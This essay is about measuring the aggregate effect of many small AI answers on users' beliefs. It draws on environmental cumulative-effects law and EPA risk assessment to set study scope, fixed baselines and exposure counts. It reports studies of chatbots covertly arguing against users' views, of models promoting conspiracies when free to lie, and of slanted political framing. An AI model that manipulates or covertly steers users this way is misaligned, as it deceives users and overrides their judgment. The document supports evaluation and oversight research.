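# Measuring the aggregate influence of many small AI nudges on user beliefs

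## What aggregate influence is, and why testing one answer at a time misses it

Aggregate influence is the combined effect of many AI answers, recommendations and framings on what people believe or value. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer everyday questions about health, money, history and politics, and any answer can shift the reader's view, though usually too little for anyone to notice or object to. Researchers want to know whether these small shifts add up, in one person over months or in a whole population at once, and how an evaluator could tell. The usual safety test grades answers one at a time, so it can't measure their combined effect.

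### One user, one year

In a working paper, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) counted more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025, who sent around 18 billion messages a week. That is about 26 messages per user per week, or 1,300 a year. Users ask for information or advice in about 49% of messages, according to a United Nations University summary of the same research, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. So the average user asks for information or advice about 650 times a year.

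Suppose a user puts her 650 questions to an assistant with a slight political lean. One in ten touches on something political, such as why a strike happened, what a minimum wage does, or how another country pays for its hospitals. Its answers to these are all accurate, but each puts one side's considerations first or gives them an extra sentence.

Answers like these can shift people's opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's version. Others read a version by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with either its default framing or a liberal or conservative framing requested by the researchers. The AI summaries were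 factually accurate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of the default AI version averaged 3.57 on related policy questions, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia. The experiment covered only two events and measured opinions immediately after reading. It also only compared the texts with each other, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o, Wikipedia or both were off-centre.

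OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a fairly careful way to review answers one at a time. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics and had a second model grade each response from 0 to 1 for five forms of bias, including one-sided coverage and personal political opinion. The method can count an answer as slanted even if all its facts are correct. When OpenAI applied it to a sample of real traffic, it estimated that under 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. At 1,300 responses a year, the average user would see fewer than one flagged answer in seven years. But even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, do not score zero. Turning scores into a rate requires a cutoff for what counts as a sign of bias, and any lean below that cutoff is counted as zero.

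Other tests produced very different numbers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises a Washington Post test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. A reply to that test, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, found a slight leftward tendency in ChatGPT under conditions its author considers fairer and more realistic. Much of the gap between 0.01% and 80% probably comes from the denominator, since most traffic has nothing to do with politics and the Post asked only political questions. None of these figures measures how far a reader's belief moved.

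That limitation applies to every test that scores one answer at a time. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) describes this response-centred paradigm, in which a model responds to an input and the evaluator checks the output against a reference, a rubric or a judge's opinion. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) point out that some behaviours are "compositional": they become concerning only through repetition, so a test of isolated responses cannot detect them. Their benchmark runs six-turn conversations between a model and a simulated user. This improves on single-response tests, but a simulated user has no beliefs to change, and six turns is about two days of average use.

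*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same account. The paper presents this as a scenario to investigate and does not claim that it is common. Its narrower point seems hard to dispute. Finding no unacceptable response in a sample gives an evaluator evidence about the responses, but not about the effects of sustained use. An evaluator can also show colleagues a dangerous answer, while a gradual change in someone's confidence leaves no single answer to show.

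### Terms and units

A *nudge* is any AI answer, recommendation, framing or omission that could shift a user's beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it to. Behavioural economists use the word more narrowly, for a deliberate design choice that steers people without forbidding anything. An *exposure* is one instance of a user encountering a nudge, so a slanted summary that a million people each read once is one nudge and a million exposures.

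A *push* is the size and direction of the change in belief that one nudge causes. It has to be measured on a continuous scale because, as *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) notes, a user may reach the same final decision after an AI response but hold it with more or less confidence. An evaluator who records only the decision will record that push as zero.

*Belief drift* is the change in a user's beliefs or values over many exposures, compared with what would have happened without them. *Aggregate influence* is the drift that all the exposures cause together, in one person or across a population. In symbols, for a time T:

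drift(T) = [belief at T with the exposures − belief at T without them] ÷ SD

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much people's answers typically vary. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Dividing a difference in answers by the SD lets an evaluator compare results from a five-point scale with results from a hundred-point scale. The 0.1-point gap that Shu and colleagues found equals 0.14 SD, enough to move a person from the exact middle of the population past about 6% of the others. A weakness of this unit is that the same movement looks larger among people who already think alike, because their SD is smaller.

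Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposures. Comparing a person's views in January and December doesn't isolate the assistant's effect, because elections, layoffs and friends also change opinions. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't isolate it either. If heavy users grow more isolated, the assistant may be isolating them, or their isolation may be leading them to use it. Random assignment solves both problems. If a coin toss decides who gets which assistant, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and the same news reaches both. Any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the assistant.

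Chance differences between groups shrink slowly, though, as the groups grow. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD) between two equal groups, at the conventional 5% false-alarm rate, a researcher needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people in each group, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an effect of 0.36 SD from one openly persuasive conversation and 0.034 SD from eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly against the user's view.

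| Effect | Size in SD | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation (Kalla) | 0.36 | about 120 |
| Default AI summaries against Wikipedia (Shu and colleagues) | 0.14 | about 800 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument (Kalla) | 0.034 | about 13,600 |
| One slightly slanted answer (assumed) | 0.005 | about 630,000 |

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by also questioning people beforehand. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, the required sample falls by 64%, for example from 13,600 to 4,900.

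The last row shows why a better test of single answers would not help. It would need 1.3 million people, and no laboratory will recruit that many to test one paragraph about a strike. Yet if the imaginary user's 65 political answers each pushed her views 0.005 SD the same way, and every push lasted, her views would end the year 0.33 SD from where they would otherwise have been. A trial with 150 people in each group could detect that, so the total effect may be measurable even when the effect of each answer is not. The pushes may not add up this way, though. They may fade, or weaken as they repeat, and Kalla's small eight-week figure is a reason not to simply multiply.

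### Three kinds of accumulation

The simplest case is one system influencing one person over time. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this. Cognitive drift is a gradual, systematic change in a person's beliefs, in the confidence she requires before accepting something, or in the frame through which she interprets events. Behavioural drift is the matching change in how much she delegates to the AI, how often she checks it, and what she decides afterwards. In one example, a person begins by exploring arguments with an AI system and ends up sharing its political claims in public without verifying them. The user's changed habits also affect what she asks next, and so what the AI answers. The paper offers conjectures more than findings. Because a single survey will often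 miss incremental change, the evaluator has to question the same people repeatedly, and should track how they search and verify as well as what they believe.

One person may also use several AI systems, such as a chatbot at work, another on her phone, and AI summaries above her search results. If most of them lean the same way, as the Washington Post test suggests, their effects may add up, but opposing effects may cancel. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles. They found a relative rightward shift in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from the company xAI, within the subset of articles that diverged from Wikipedia. A provider that studies only its own logs cannot tell whether the effects add up or cancel. Measurement has to start with an inventory of everything the person consults. A trial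 needs at least four groups (system A, system B, both, neither) to test whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

One system can also influence millions of people at once. DoNews (2026), a Chinese news service citing Bloomberg, put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion in December. At that scale, a drift too small to matter to any individual can matter in total. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, an average shift of 0.05 SD changes about 2 answers in 100, which is 2 million people in an electorate of 100 million. The slants of millions of different human advisers partly offset each other, but a shared assistant's slant is not offset that way.

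An evaluator needs to measure the spread of a population's beliefs as well as the average shift. A chatbot that argued against everybody's existing view would pull both camps toward the middle, and one that flattered everybody would drive them apart, but the average might not change in either case. The average can also hide effects on subgroups. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticizes social media research for pooling very different users and designs into one measure of screen time and then finding a small average effect. Users also talk to non-users. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect that when AI makes one family member more certain, the whole household's standards of evidence will loosen. If that happens, comparing individual users with individual non-users will understate the effect, because the non-users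 have been influenced too, and the evaluator would do better to compare whole towns or regions.

### Drift, learning and manipulation

A student who spends a year asking an accurate assistant about statistics should end it with different beliefs. That change counts as drift under the definition above, and she wanted it to be large. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues say that drift is not inherently harmful, but they add that accurate answers can raise a person's confidence more than her understanding, because people treat fluent and responsive prose as a sign of competence.

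So we can't tell from the size of a drift whether it was good for the user. In four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. When the model was free to lie, it could raise average belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. User satisfaction would also have been a poor guide, because participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

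Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Li and colleagues also count influence as manipulative if it exploits a person's vulnerabilities or hides its purpose. By that definition, the covert chatbot in Kalla's trial was manipulative even if all its arguments were sound. The open conversation had ten times the effect but was not necessarily manipulative, so a smaller shift in beliefs can be more objectionable than a larger one.

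An evaluator therefore has to record at least four things about any drift: its size, its direction, whether it brought the belief closer to the evidence, and whether the user knew of the influence and agreed to it. When the belief is a value, such as how much growth to give up for equality, there is no correct answer to check it against, so the evaluator has to rely more on direction and consent. The GPT-4o history summaries are hard to classify even with all four recorded. It is hard to call their influence manipulation, since the facts were right and nobody had told the default version to persuade. But "learning" seems too generous, because a reader who wanted to know about a strike had not asked for a new opinion on strikes.

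### Older fields with the same problem

Toxicologists have long studied mixtures that cause visible harm even though each chemical in them is below its harmful dose. Public health agencies developed cumulative risk assessment to estimate the combined burden on a community that faces pollution, poor housing and other stresses together. Environmental law has had to deal with projects that are each minor when an agency approves them but together drain a wetland. People in all three fields found that they could approve every part of a harmful whole by testing each part separately, and they built methods for setting boundaries, adding unlike things together and assigning responsibility. It is unclear which of these methods carry over to beliefs, because a nudge has a direction, it may be welcome, and the person who receives it can argue back.

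## Setting the scope: lessons from the law of cumulative environmental effects

Before adding nudges together, an evaluator has to decide which nudges to count, whose beliefs to measure, over what period, and against what baseline. Environmental lawyers and planners have argued about the same kinds of decisions for half a century. They never agreed on how to add up effects, but they learned, often by losing in court, how a badly chosen scope can hide a real effect.

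### The American rule and its cases

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they build, fund or approve it. An agency that has properly described the harm may still go ahead. Officials saw almost at once that studying projects one by one could miss much of the damage. Guidelines from 1970 warned of decisions whose effects are limited individually but considerable together, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook for the people who write these studies.

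In 1978 the Council, a White House office, turned the warning into a rule for every federal agency. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to the effects of all other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whichever agency or person undertakes them. Such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". In practice, an agency licensing a dam could not ignore the next dam upstream just because somebody else owned it. In *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA and Its Interpretation*, Schultz (2012) finds from the Act's legislative history that its drafters had wanted this kind of analysis from the start.

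The courts had already begun to set limits on cumulative review. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to study coal development across the whole Northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court refused to require the study because the department had not proposed a plan for the whole region. But the Court also held that an agency must consider pending proposals together when they would have combined effects on a region, and both sides of the argument over scope have since quoted the case.

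An agency can also make a large effect look small by assessing a project in parts. In the 1980s the US Forest Service wanted to build a logging road in an Idaho national forest. It assessed the road alone, found no significant effect, and left the timber sales for later assessments. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the agency had to assess the road and the sales together, because the road would be built only for the timber, which couldn't be taken out without it. The judges added that sales certain enough to justify building the road were also certain enough to assess.

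Agencies mostly failed to do what the rule required. The Council on Environmental Quality cites a sample of 89 short environmental assessments from the first half of 1992, fourteen years after the rule. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. One review of 90 methods found that even the 12 most promising failed to meet all the criteria for a cumulative analysis. Most could describe cumulative effects but were bad at quantifying them. An evaluator of AI can therefore use the law's ideas about scope but will need other methods to calculate the aggregate effect.

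### Starting from the trout

An ordinary environmental study begins with a project and follows its effects outward. The Council's handbook recommends starting instead with the river, fishery or neighbourhood at risk and asking what affects it. In one of its examples, a developer proposes a power plant upstream of a trout spawning area. The analyst should include an existing mine and a planned logging operation, because both affect the spawning area. The analyst can leave out some farmland, even though it is close to the project, because its sediment enters the river downstream of the spawning area.

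The same reasoning sets the study's boundaries. Pollution spreads through a watershed across county lines, so the analyst should study the whole watershed, even though no single authority runs it. More than 400 agencies may make decisions that affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Under the handbook's rule, the analyst widens the boundary until the resource is no longer significantly affected or the people concerned no longer care about the effect.

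Canadian assessors reached a similar position for a different reason. Their early assessments tried to cover every conceivable impact, which took a lot of time and produced little useful information. In 1983 Gordon Beanlands and Peter Duinker proposed studying a short list of important things thoroughly instead. Assessors now call these *valued components*, and the lists have grown from fish and wetlands to include health, culture and local economies. To be listed, a component must be present in the area and vulnerable to harm from the project. Assessors also consider whether they can measure the effects on it and whether another component would represent it better. They then study it within three nested areas: the project's footprint, the surrounding area it affects, and a wider region where its effects may overlap with those of other projects.

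Naming a valued component doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the result. *The insignificance of thresholds in environmental impact assessment* (2018) found that Canadian assessors tested fewer than one in ten components against a defined limit. Even when an impact exceeded the limit, they often called it insignificant.

### Many permits, one broken treaty

In 1900 the ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations, in northeastern British Columbia, joined Treaty 8 with the Crown. The treaty protected their right to hunt, trap and fish, and the Crown's negotiators promised that they would be as free to do so as if they had never signed. The treaty also let the government "take up" land for settlement, mining, logging and other purposes. Over the following decades the province authorised oil and gas development, logging, mines, hydroelectric works and farm clearing across the territory.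 The community did not claim that any single permit had ended the hunting.

In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the Supreme Court of British Columbia found that the cumulative effects of industrial development had infringed a First Nation's treaty rights. The province wanted the court to ask whether the community had any meaningful rights left. Justice Burke instead asked whether development had significantly diminished the community's ability to use its rights, and found that it had. She also found that the province had known of the community's concerns for at least ten years and still had no enforceable way of taking cumulative effects into account. *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty* (Terry, Fortier et al., 2021) describes this as the first time a Canadian court had found a treaty infringement based on the combined effects of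 decades of policies and permits rather than a specific project.

The judgment has about 2,000 paragraphs (Olszynski, 2024), and much of it concerns how the province granted approvals. Officials had policies on cumulative effects, but their case-by-case decisions didn't adequately account for those effects. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) report in *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* that the court ordered the province to negotiate with the community over rules for managing cumulative effects. The province did not appeal, according to commentary collected in vLex's *Yahey v. British Columbia*.

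Two features of the case carry over to AI. Burke measured the loss against a promise made in 1899 and 1900, so decades of gradual change could not shift the baseline. She also did not have to identify which permit broke the treaty, because one government had authorised them all. An AI developer likewise authorises all of its own releases, but no one authorises all the assistants, feeds and search summaries that a person uses.

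### How US law has narrowed

US law has moved the other way. Regulations repealed the 1978 definition and instructed agencies to ignore effects they had no authority to prevent (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The Biden administration restored the definition in 2022. In February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew all of the Council's NEPA regulations, effective 11 April (Paterson, 2026, *After Cumulative Effects*). The Council pointed out in a memorandum that the relevant section of the Act doesn't use the term "cumulative effects".

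Seven weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The board's environmental study, more than 3,600 pages long, noted that the railway might lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse either. An appeals court threw out the approval because those effects were foreseeable. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with three justices relying on narrower grounds. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if those effects are foreseeable, and that courts should accept any reasonable and "manageable line" the agency draws. It gave particular weight to the fact that the board regulates neither wells nor refineries.

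Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, read the decision as narrowing both the environmental study and the courts' power to review it. Paterson objects that the decision replaces a question about causes with one about jurisdiction: an agency that once had to ask whether an effect was a foreseeable result of its own decision can now ask whether it regulates the activity that produces the effect. In his view, this brings back project splitting in another form, with projects divided along the boundaries between agencies.

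The Court didn't rule directly on cumulative effects, and they were still in dispute a year later. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reviewed dozens of later decisions and found that agencies won more than 80% of the time. They could still lose if they skipped the cumulative analysis or left out an obviously adjacent project. Mondaq's *Cumulative Impacts Analysis of Forest Thinning Project Inadequate Under NEPA* describes one such case, in which the Forest Service had enough information about a related forest project but did not consider its effects. Appeals courts have mostly deferred to agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*. As of June 2026, many agencies had also dropped the separate cumulative analysis from their new procedures, so WilmerHale expected the remaining legal risk to shrink.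 State law can still give agencies a reason to do the analysis. California's transport department, Caltrans, notes the federal repeal at the top of its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* but leaves it up because it is useful under the state's own environmental law.

The U.S. Supreme Court was deciding what judges may force an agency to write, and the Court acknowledged that an agency following good practice might write more. Its ruling doesn't rest on a finding that small effects don't add up. An evaluator choosing a method can therefore follow the older, wider rule, but the majority's practical objections to that rule still need an answer.

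### Is the analysis boundless, and the blame arbitrary?

The majority complained that agencies had been drawn into longer and longer studies of more and more remote effects. Setting the scope looks even harder for beliefs than for rivers, since parents, newspapers, sermons and bad days at work all influence what people believe. The environmental planner Charles Eccleston has also pointed out a logical problem. If a place has already suffered significant damage, the total damage remains significant after any addition, however trivial, so an agency that read the rule strictly could never call a new project there insignificant.

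The Council advised analysts to "count what counts" and leave out anything that doesn't affect the resource. AI evaluators can also use random assignment, which planners rarely can, to balance other influences on users' beliefs, such as newspapers and bad days, across groups on average. Their list therefore only has to include sources whose effects someone wants to separate, or that might change how the assistant's nudges work.

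Eccleston's solution is to judge each project by how far it shifts conditions from where they would otherwise be. This allows a trivial project to go ahead, but it would also allow a hundred of them in a row, which was the original problem. It seems better to use the total effect to decide whether there is a problem, and the increment from a particular release to decide what to do about that release.

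Attribution is a harder problem, and I think the critics are partly right about it.

Suppose assistant A alone moves a belief by 0.10 SD, assistant B alone also moves it by 0.10 SD, and the two together move it by 0.30 SD. The extra 0.10 SD can't be attributed to either assistant alone, so any way of dividing it between them is a convention. Similarly, if a series of releases crosses a limit at the seventh, the seventh gets the blame only because of when it was released.

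*Yahey* shows that a court can find harm without dividing it among those who caused it. We can also give a definite answer to a narrower question, which is how much the drift would fall if one developer fixed its own product and everything else stayed the same. In the example, it would fall by 0.20 SD for either assistant. These two reductions add up to 0.40 SD, more than the whole effect, so they can't serve as shares of blame, but each developer can use its own figure to see what a repair would achieve.

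This also answers the argument from jurisdiction. The three justices who wrote separately in the railway case thought an agency has to study effects only if the information could change what it does. The developer of A can't rewrite a rival's assistant, B, but it needs to know about B to judge how much its own repair matters. Removing A's influence reduces the shift in beliefs by 0.10 SD if B is absent and by 0.20 SD if B is present.

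### Scoping a study of trust

Li and colleagues, for example, raised the worry that an assistant might keep confirming a user's suspicion that other people can't be trusted. A study that started from the product would take the newest feature and look for whatever it changed. A study that started from the belief would choose one like "most people can be trusted", which the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, has asked about since 1972. This belief passes the Canadian tests well enough, because people hold views on it, assistants touch on it whenever somebody describes a quarrel, and a survey can measure it.

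More trout is nearly always better, but trust should sometimes fall. A woman whose business partner is robbing her, for example, ought to trust him less. Protecting the belief therefore has to mean protecting it from changes that the evidence doesn't support or that the user never agreed to, rather than keeping trust high.

Next, the evaluator should list the sources of influence, including companion apps, rival chatbots and any social feed that an AI system ranks. A coding assistant probably doesn't belong there, even if the user spends six hours a day with it, because it rarely discusses other people. Following the logic of *Thomas v. Peterson*, the evaluator should test two features of the developer's own product together if the company's plans for one depend on the other. For example, if one team ships a memory feature and another ships a warmer tone, each may pass its own test, but together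 they produce an assistant that remembers and sympathises with every grievance.

The time window should include releases the developer has already planned and continue after a feature is removed, since the beliefs it influenced may persist. For the population, the three nested Canadian areas translate fairly directly into users, the people they live with, and the wider town or region. The Council on Environmental Quality also advised analysts to assess smaller communities within the area separately, and teenagers and very heavy users would likewise need their own estimates. The evaluator should record all of these choices before seeing any results, because someone who picks the window afterwards can usually find one in which the effect disappears.

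The baseline needs a comparison group as well as a date, because some beliefs were already changing before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. In the General Social Survey, for example, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018.

### Ten releases that raise no flag

Suppose a developer tests every release by randomly giving some users the new version and others the previous one, waiting eight weeks, and flagging the release if average trust differs between the two groups by more than 0.05 SD. Over a year it ships ten releases, and each one lowers trust by 0.03 SD compared with the one before.

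| Release | Drop from previous release (SD) | Flag? | Drop from release 0 (SD) | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | no | 0.03 | no |
| 2 | 0.03 | no | 0.06 | yes |
| 5 | 0.03 | no | 0.15 | yes |
| 10 | 0.03 | no | 0.30 | yes |

The developer's rule never flags a release, because the baseline moves with every release. With a fixed baseline, it would raise a flag at the second release. By the tenth, the total shift is large enough to turn an even split on a yes-or-no question into roughly 38 to 62. The rule would have allowed an even larger shift, since ten releases at exactly 0.05 SD each would add up to 0.50 SD.

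Adding the steps is safe here in a way that adding up single answers is not. If r₀ is the average belief of people who spend eight weeks with release 0, r₁ the average with release 1, and so on, then

(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (r₁₀ − r₉) = r₁₀ − r₀

The intermediate terms cancel, whatever happens within each eight-week period, but the identity requires the same kind of users, the same trial length and the same SD throughout. If the people testing release 7 have already spent months using releases 1 to 6, each step measures something slightly different and the identity may not hold.

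Measurement noise makes the moving baseline look safer than it is. With about 6,300 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD, a true change of 0.03 SD would still measure above 0.05 SD about 13% of the time. Over ten releases, each tested on new groups, the developer would have about a 75% chance of seeing at least one flag. It would presumably rerun that test, get a result near 0.03 SD, and clear the release, which would be correct under its own rule. A single trial comparing release 10 with release 0 would need only about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the whole drift.

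A fixed baseline has drawbacks. The developer has to keep release 0 running, and the model slowly becomes outdated. Some of the gap between release 0 and release 10 may reflect new facts that users were right to learn, so a flag is a reason to look more closely, not a finding of harm.

Release 0 may also have had a slant. The Council's handbook includes an illustrative table in which a proposed project raises a fish population by 5%. That is an improvement on today's river, but the population is still 48% below its 1950 level after counting all past, present and future actions. To find out how far release 0 had already moved people, the evaluator needs a group that doesn't use the assistant at all.

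The developer will eventually have to replace release 0 as the reference, and should then carry the old total forward. If release 10 becomes the baseline, the record for release 11 should start at 0.30 SD. Starting again from zero would bring back the moving baseline, although it would move less often.

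## Counting the nudges and estimating the push of each

Once an evaluator has chosen a belief, a population and a baseline, they still need to estimate how many nudges on that belief reach each user and how far each nudge moves them. Pesticide regulators face much the same problem, since a child may take in traces of a dozen products from food, tap water and carpet. Their procedure is a good guide to organising the count, but it helps much less with estimating the push of each nudge.

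### How regulators count small doses

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long assessed most chemicals one at a time. In 1996 the Food Quality Protection Act required the agency to consider together all pesticides that harm the body through a common mechanism, and to count exposure through food and every other route outside work. EPA's *Framework for Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2003) set out a general three-phase procedure. Assessors plan the study and formulate the problem, then analyse exposures and effects, then describe the combined risk and its uncertainty.

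EPA's *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* (2025) uses "aggregate exposure" for exposure to one agent from all sources and "cumulative exposure" for exposure to several agents. Aggregate influence on a belief includes every kind of nudge, so it is closer to what EPA calls cumulative exposure.

| Step | Pesticides | AI answers about whether people can be trusted |
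|---|---|---|
| Frame the problem | Which health effect, in whom | Which belief, whose, over what period |
| Group by common mechanism | Organophosphates, which block the same enzyme | Replies that endorse a user's suspicion of somebody |
| Sum over all routes | Food, water, home and garden | Chatbots, companion apps, search summaries, suggested emails |
| Include non-chemical stressors | Poverty, chronic stress | Loneliness, a recent betrayal, frightening news |
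| Look at vulnerable groups | Infants and children | Teenagers, very heavy users, people with no settled opinion |

To frame the problem, the evaluator draws what the EPA calls a conceptual model, a diagram of the expected causal links from source to effect. For trust in other people, the diagram might start with a reply that accepts a user's account of a quarrel and end with the user expecting bad faith next time. The evaluator can use it to decide which replies to look for, and may find that a reply about locking bicycles should be left out.

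Grouping makes the task manageable. The EPA counted 19,533 pesticide products on the market in August 2001, too many to test in every combination. An assistant's answers are far more numerous and rarely repeat word for word, so an evaluator needs groups even more. A toxicologist can check which enzyme a chemical blocks, but no similar test shows how a paragraph influences a reader. A reply that endorses a suspicion and a reply that leaves out the innocent explanation may influence the reader in the same way or in different ways. The evaluator should therefore treat the first grouping as a guess and merge or split groups after measuring their pushes.

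When summing over routes, the evaluator should include exposure at work, even though the Act excludes it. Someone who asks an office chatbot about a difficult colleague will still have the answer in mind when she gets home.

The last two steps have proved hard even for chemicals. Levy (2008), in *Is Epidemiology the Key to Cumulative Risk Assessment?*, observed that the definition of cumulative risk assessment included non-chemical stressors, but studies had not yet covered both chemical and non-chemical stressors, partly because toxicological experiments cannot reproduce many of the latter. He looked to epidemiology, which studies people in the conditions they live in. AI researchers can't assign participants to be lonely either, but they can ask about loneliness beforehand and check whether the same replies change lonely people's beliefs more. That comparison needs a much larger sample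 than estimating the average effect does.

A dose of pesticide is never negative, so EPA's procedure has no step for direction, and an evaluator of AI nudges has to add a positive or negative sign to every exposure. EPA also warned that many cumulative assessments might mainly produce a list of missing data. AI evaluation is in roughly that position, since evaluators can now count the nudges but mostly lack good estimates of the push of each.

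### From raw logs to signed exposures

To count the nudges affecting a belief such as "most people can be trusted" in one month of a chatbot's logs, the evaluator should sample users rather than conversations and read each sampled user's whole month. A random sample of conversations shows what a typical conversation contains, but it doesn't keep each person's conversations together, so the evaluator can't see when someone has met the same nudge forty times. The evaluator should also oversample heavy users, then weight them back down to their true share. Without oversampling, a sample of 1,000 people would contain only about 50 from the heaviest 5% of users.

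The next step is to find the replies that touch on the belief. A language model can do the first pass. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used one to sort messages by what the user was asking for, and checked its sorting against that of two human experts. Each expert's agreement with the model was above 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, about as high as the experts' agreement with each other. One expert also read 100 messages that the model had set aside as irrelevant and agreed with the model on 98.

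That 2% error rate is fine for a common topic but would make the count for a rare one far too low. Suppose a month's sample holds 100,000 messages and the model flags 1,000 as touching on trust. If it is wrong about 2% of the other 99,000, it has missed 1,980, nearly twice as many as it flagged. To keep the misses below about a tenth of the flagged messages, the error rate among rejected messages has to be under 0.1%. Showing that with 95% confidence would require people to read about 3,000 rejected messages and find no misses. It may take less work to have the model flag messages more liberally and have people remove the false hits.

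Coders then record the direction and strength of each remaining reply. Both depend on the baseline, so the evaluator can send the same question to release 0, the fixed reference version, and show coders the two replies side by side without saying which is which. Coders mark which reply makes other people look more trustworthy, if either does, and whether the difference is slight or strong. Comparing the replies also helps coders notice omissions, such as a missing innocent explanation, that are easy to overlook when reading one reply alone.

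A hypothetical user sends 300 messages in October. The filter picks out 24 replies, and the coders discard 4 because they concern family trusts and website certificates. Of the remaining 20, 6 treat people's motives as release 0 does, 3 make others look slightly more trustworthy, and 11 make them look less trustworthy, 8 slightly and 3 strongly. Her signed count is 3 − 11 = −8. If experiments later show that a strong nudge moves people three times as far as a slight one, her weighted count is 3 − (8 + 3 × 3) = −14.

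Seven of the 11 downward replies came on one evening, in a conversation about her sister. Seven replies in one evening may not have the same effect as seven spread over a month, so the record should include each reply's date and conversation as well as the totals.

Doing this for the whole sample might give the following invented averages, in exposures per user per month:

| Users | Share of users | Upward | Downward | Net |
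|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70% | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Regular | 25% | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Heavy | 5% | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| All | 100% | 1.5 | 3.7 | −2.1 |

Few users have a net exposure near the overall average of −2.1. Most see almost nothing on the subject, while the heaviest 5% receive 70% of the net downward exposure. At the 0.005 SD per answer assumed earlier, 30 net downward exposures in a month would lower a heavy user's trust by 0.15 SD, if every effect added up and lasted. The upward and downward columns are still useful alongside the net figure, because ten upward nudges may not undo ten downward ones.

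### Where the logs come from

A developer can read its logs, within the limits of privacy law and its own promises, but outsiders have to find conversations elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues tried several sources while studying how often people use a language model as an oracle, that is, ask it for an interpretation, judgment, decision or finished text on a personal matter with no single right answer.

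The researchers began by coding more than 68,000 prompts from two public logs. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, and ThoughtTrace holds conversations that 1,058 people had with newer models in 2026. After an earlier filter had removed purely factual and creative requests from WildChat, the coding model classed 18% of its remaining prompts as subjective personal questions, compared with 38% in ThoughtTrace. Because the same method gave shares that differ by a factor of two, a public log is a poor guide to how often the general public meets a given nudge. WildChat also has no demographic data and over-represents heavy users. The researchers removed one user's run of more than 800 nearly identical queries in a day, which makes sense when looking for trends. Anyone compiling an exposure inventory should first check whether such a run came from a script or a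 person in distress.

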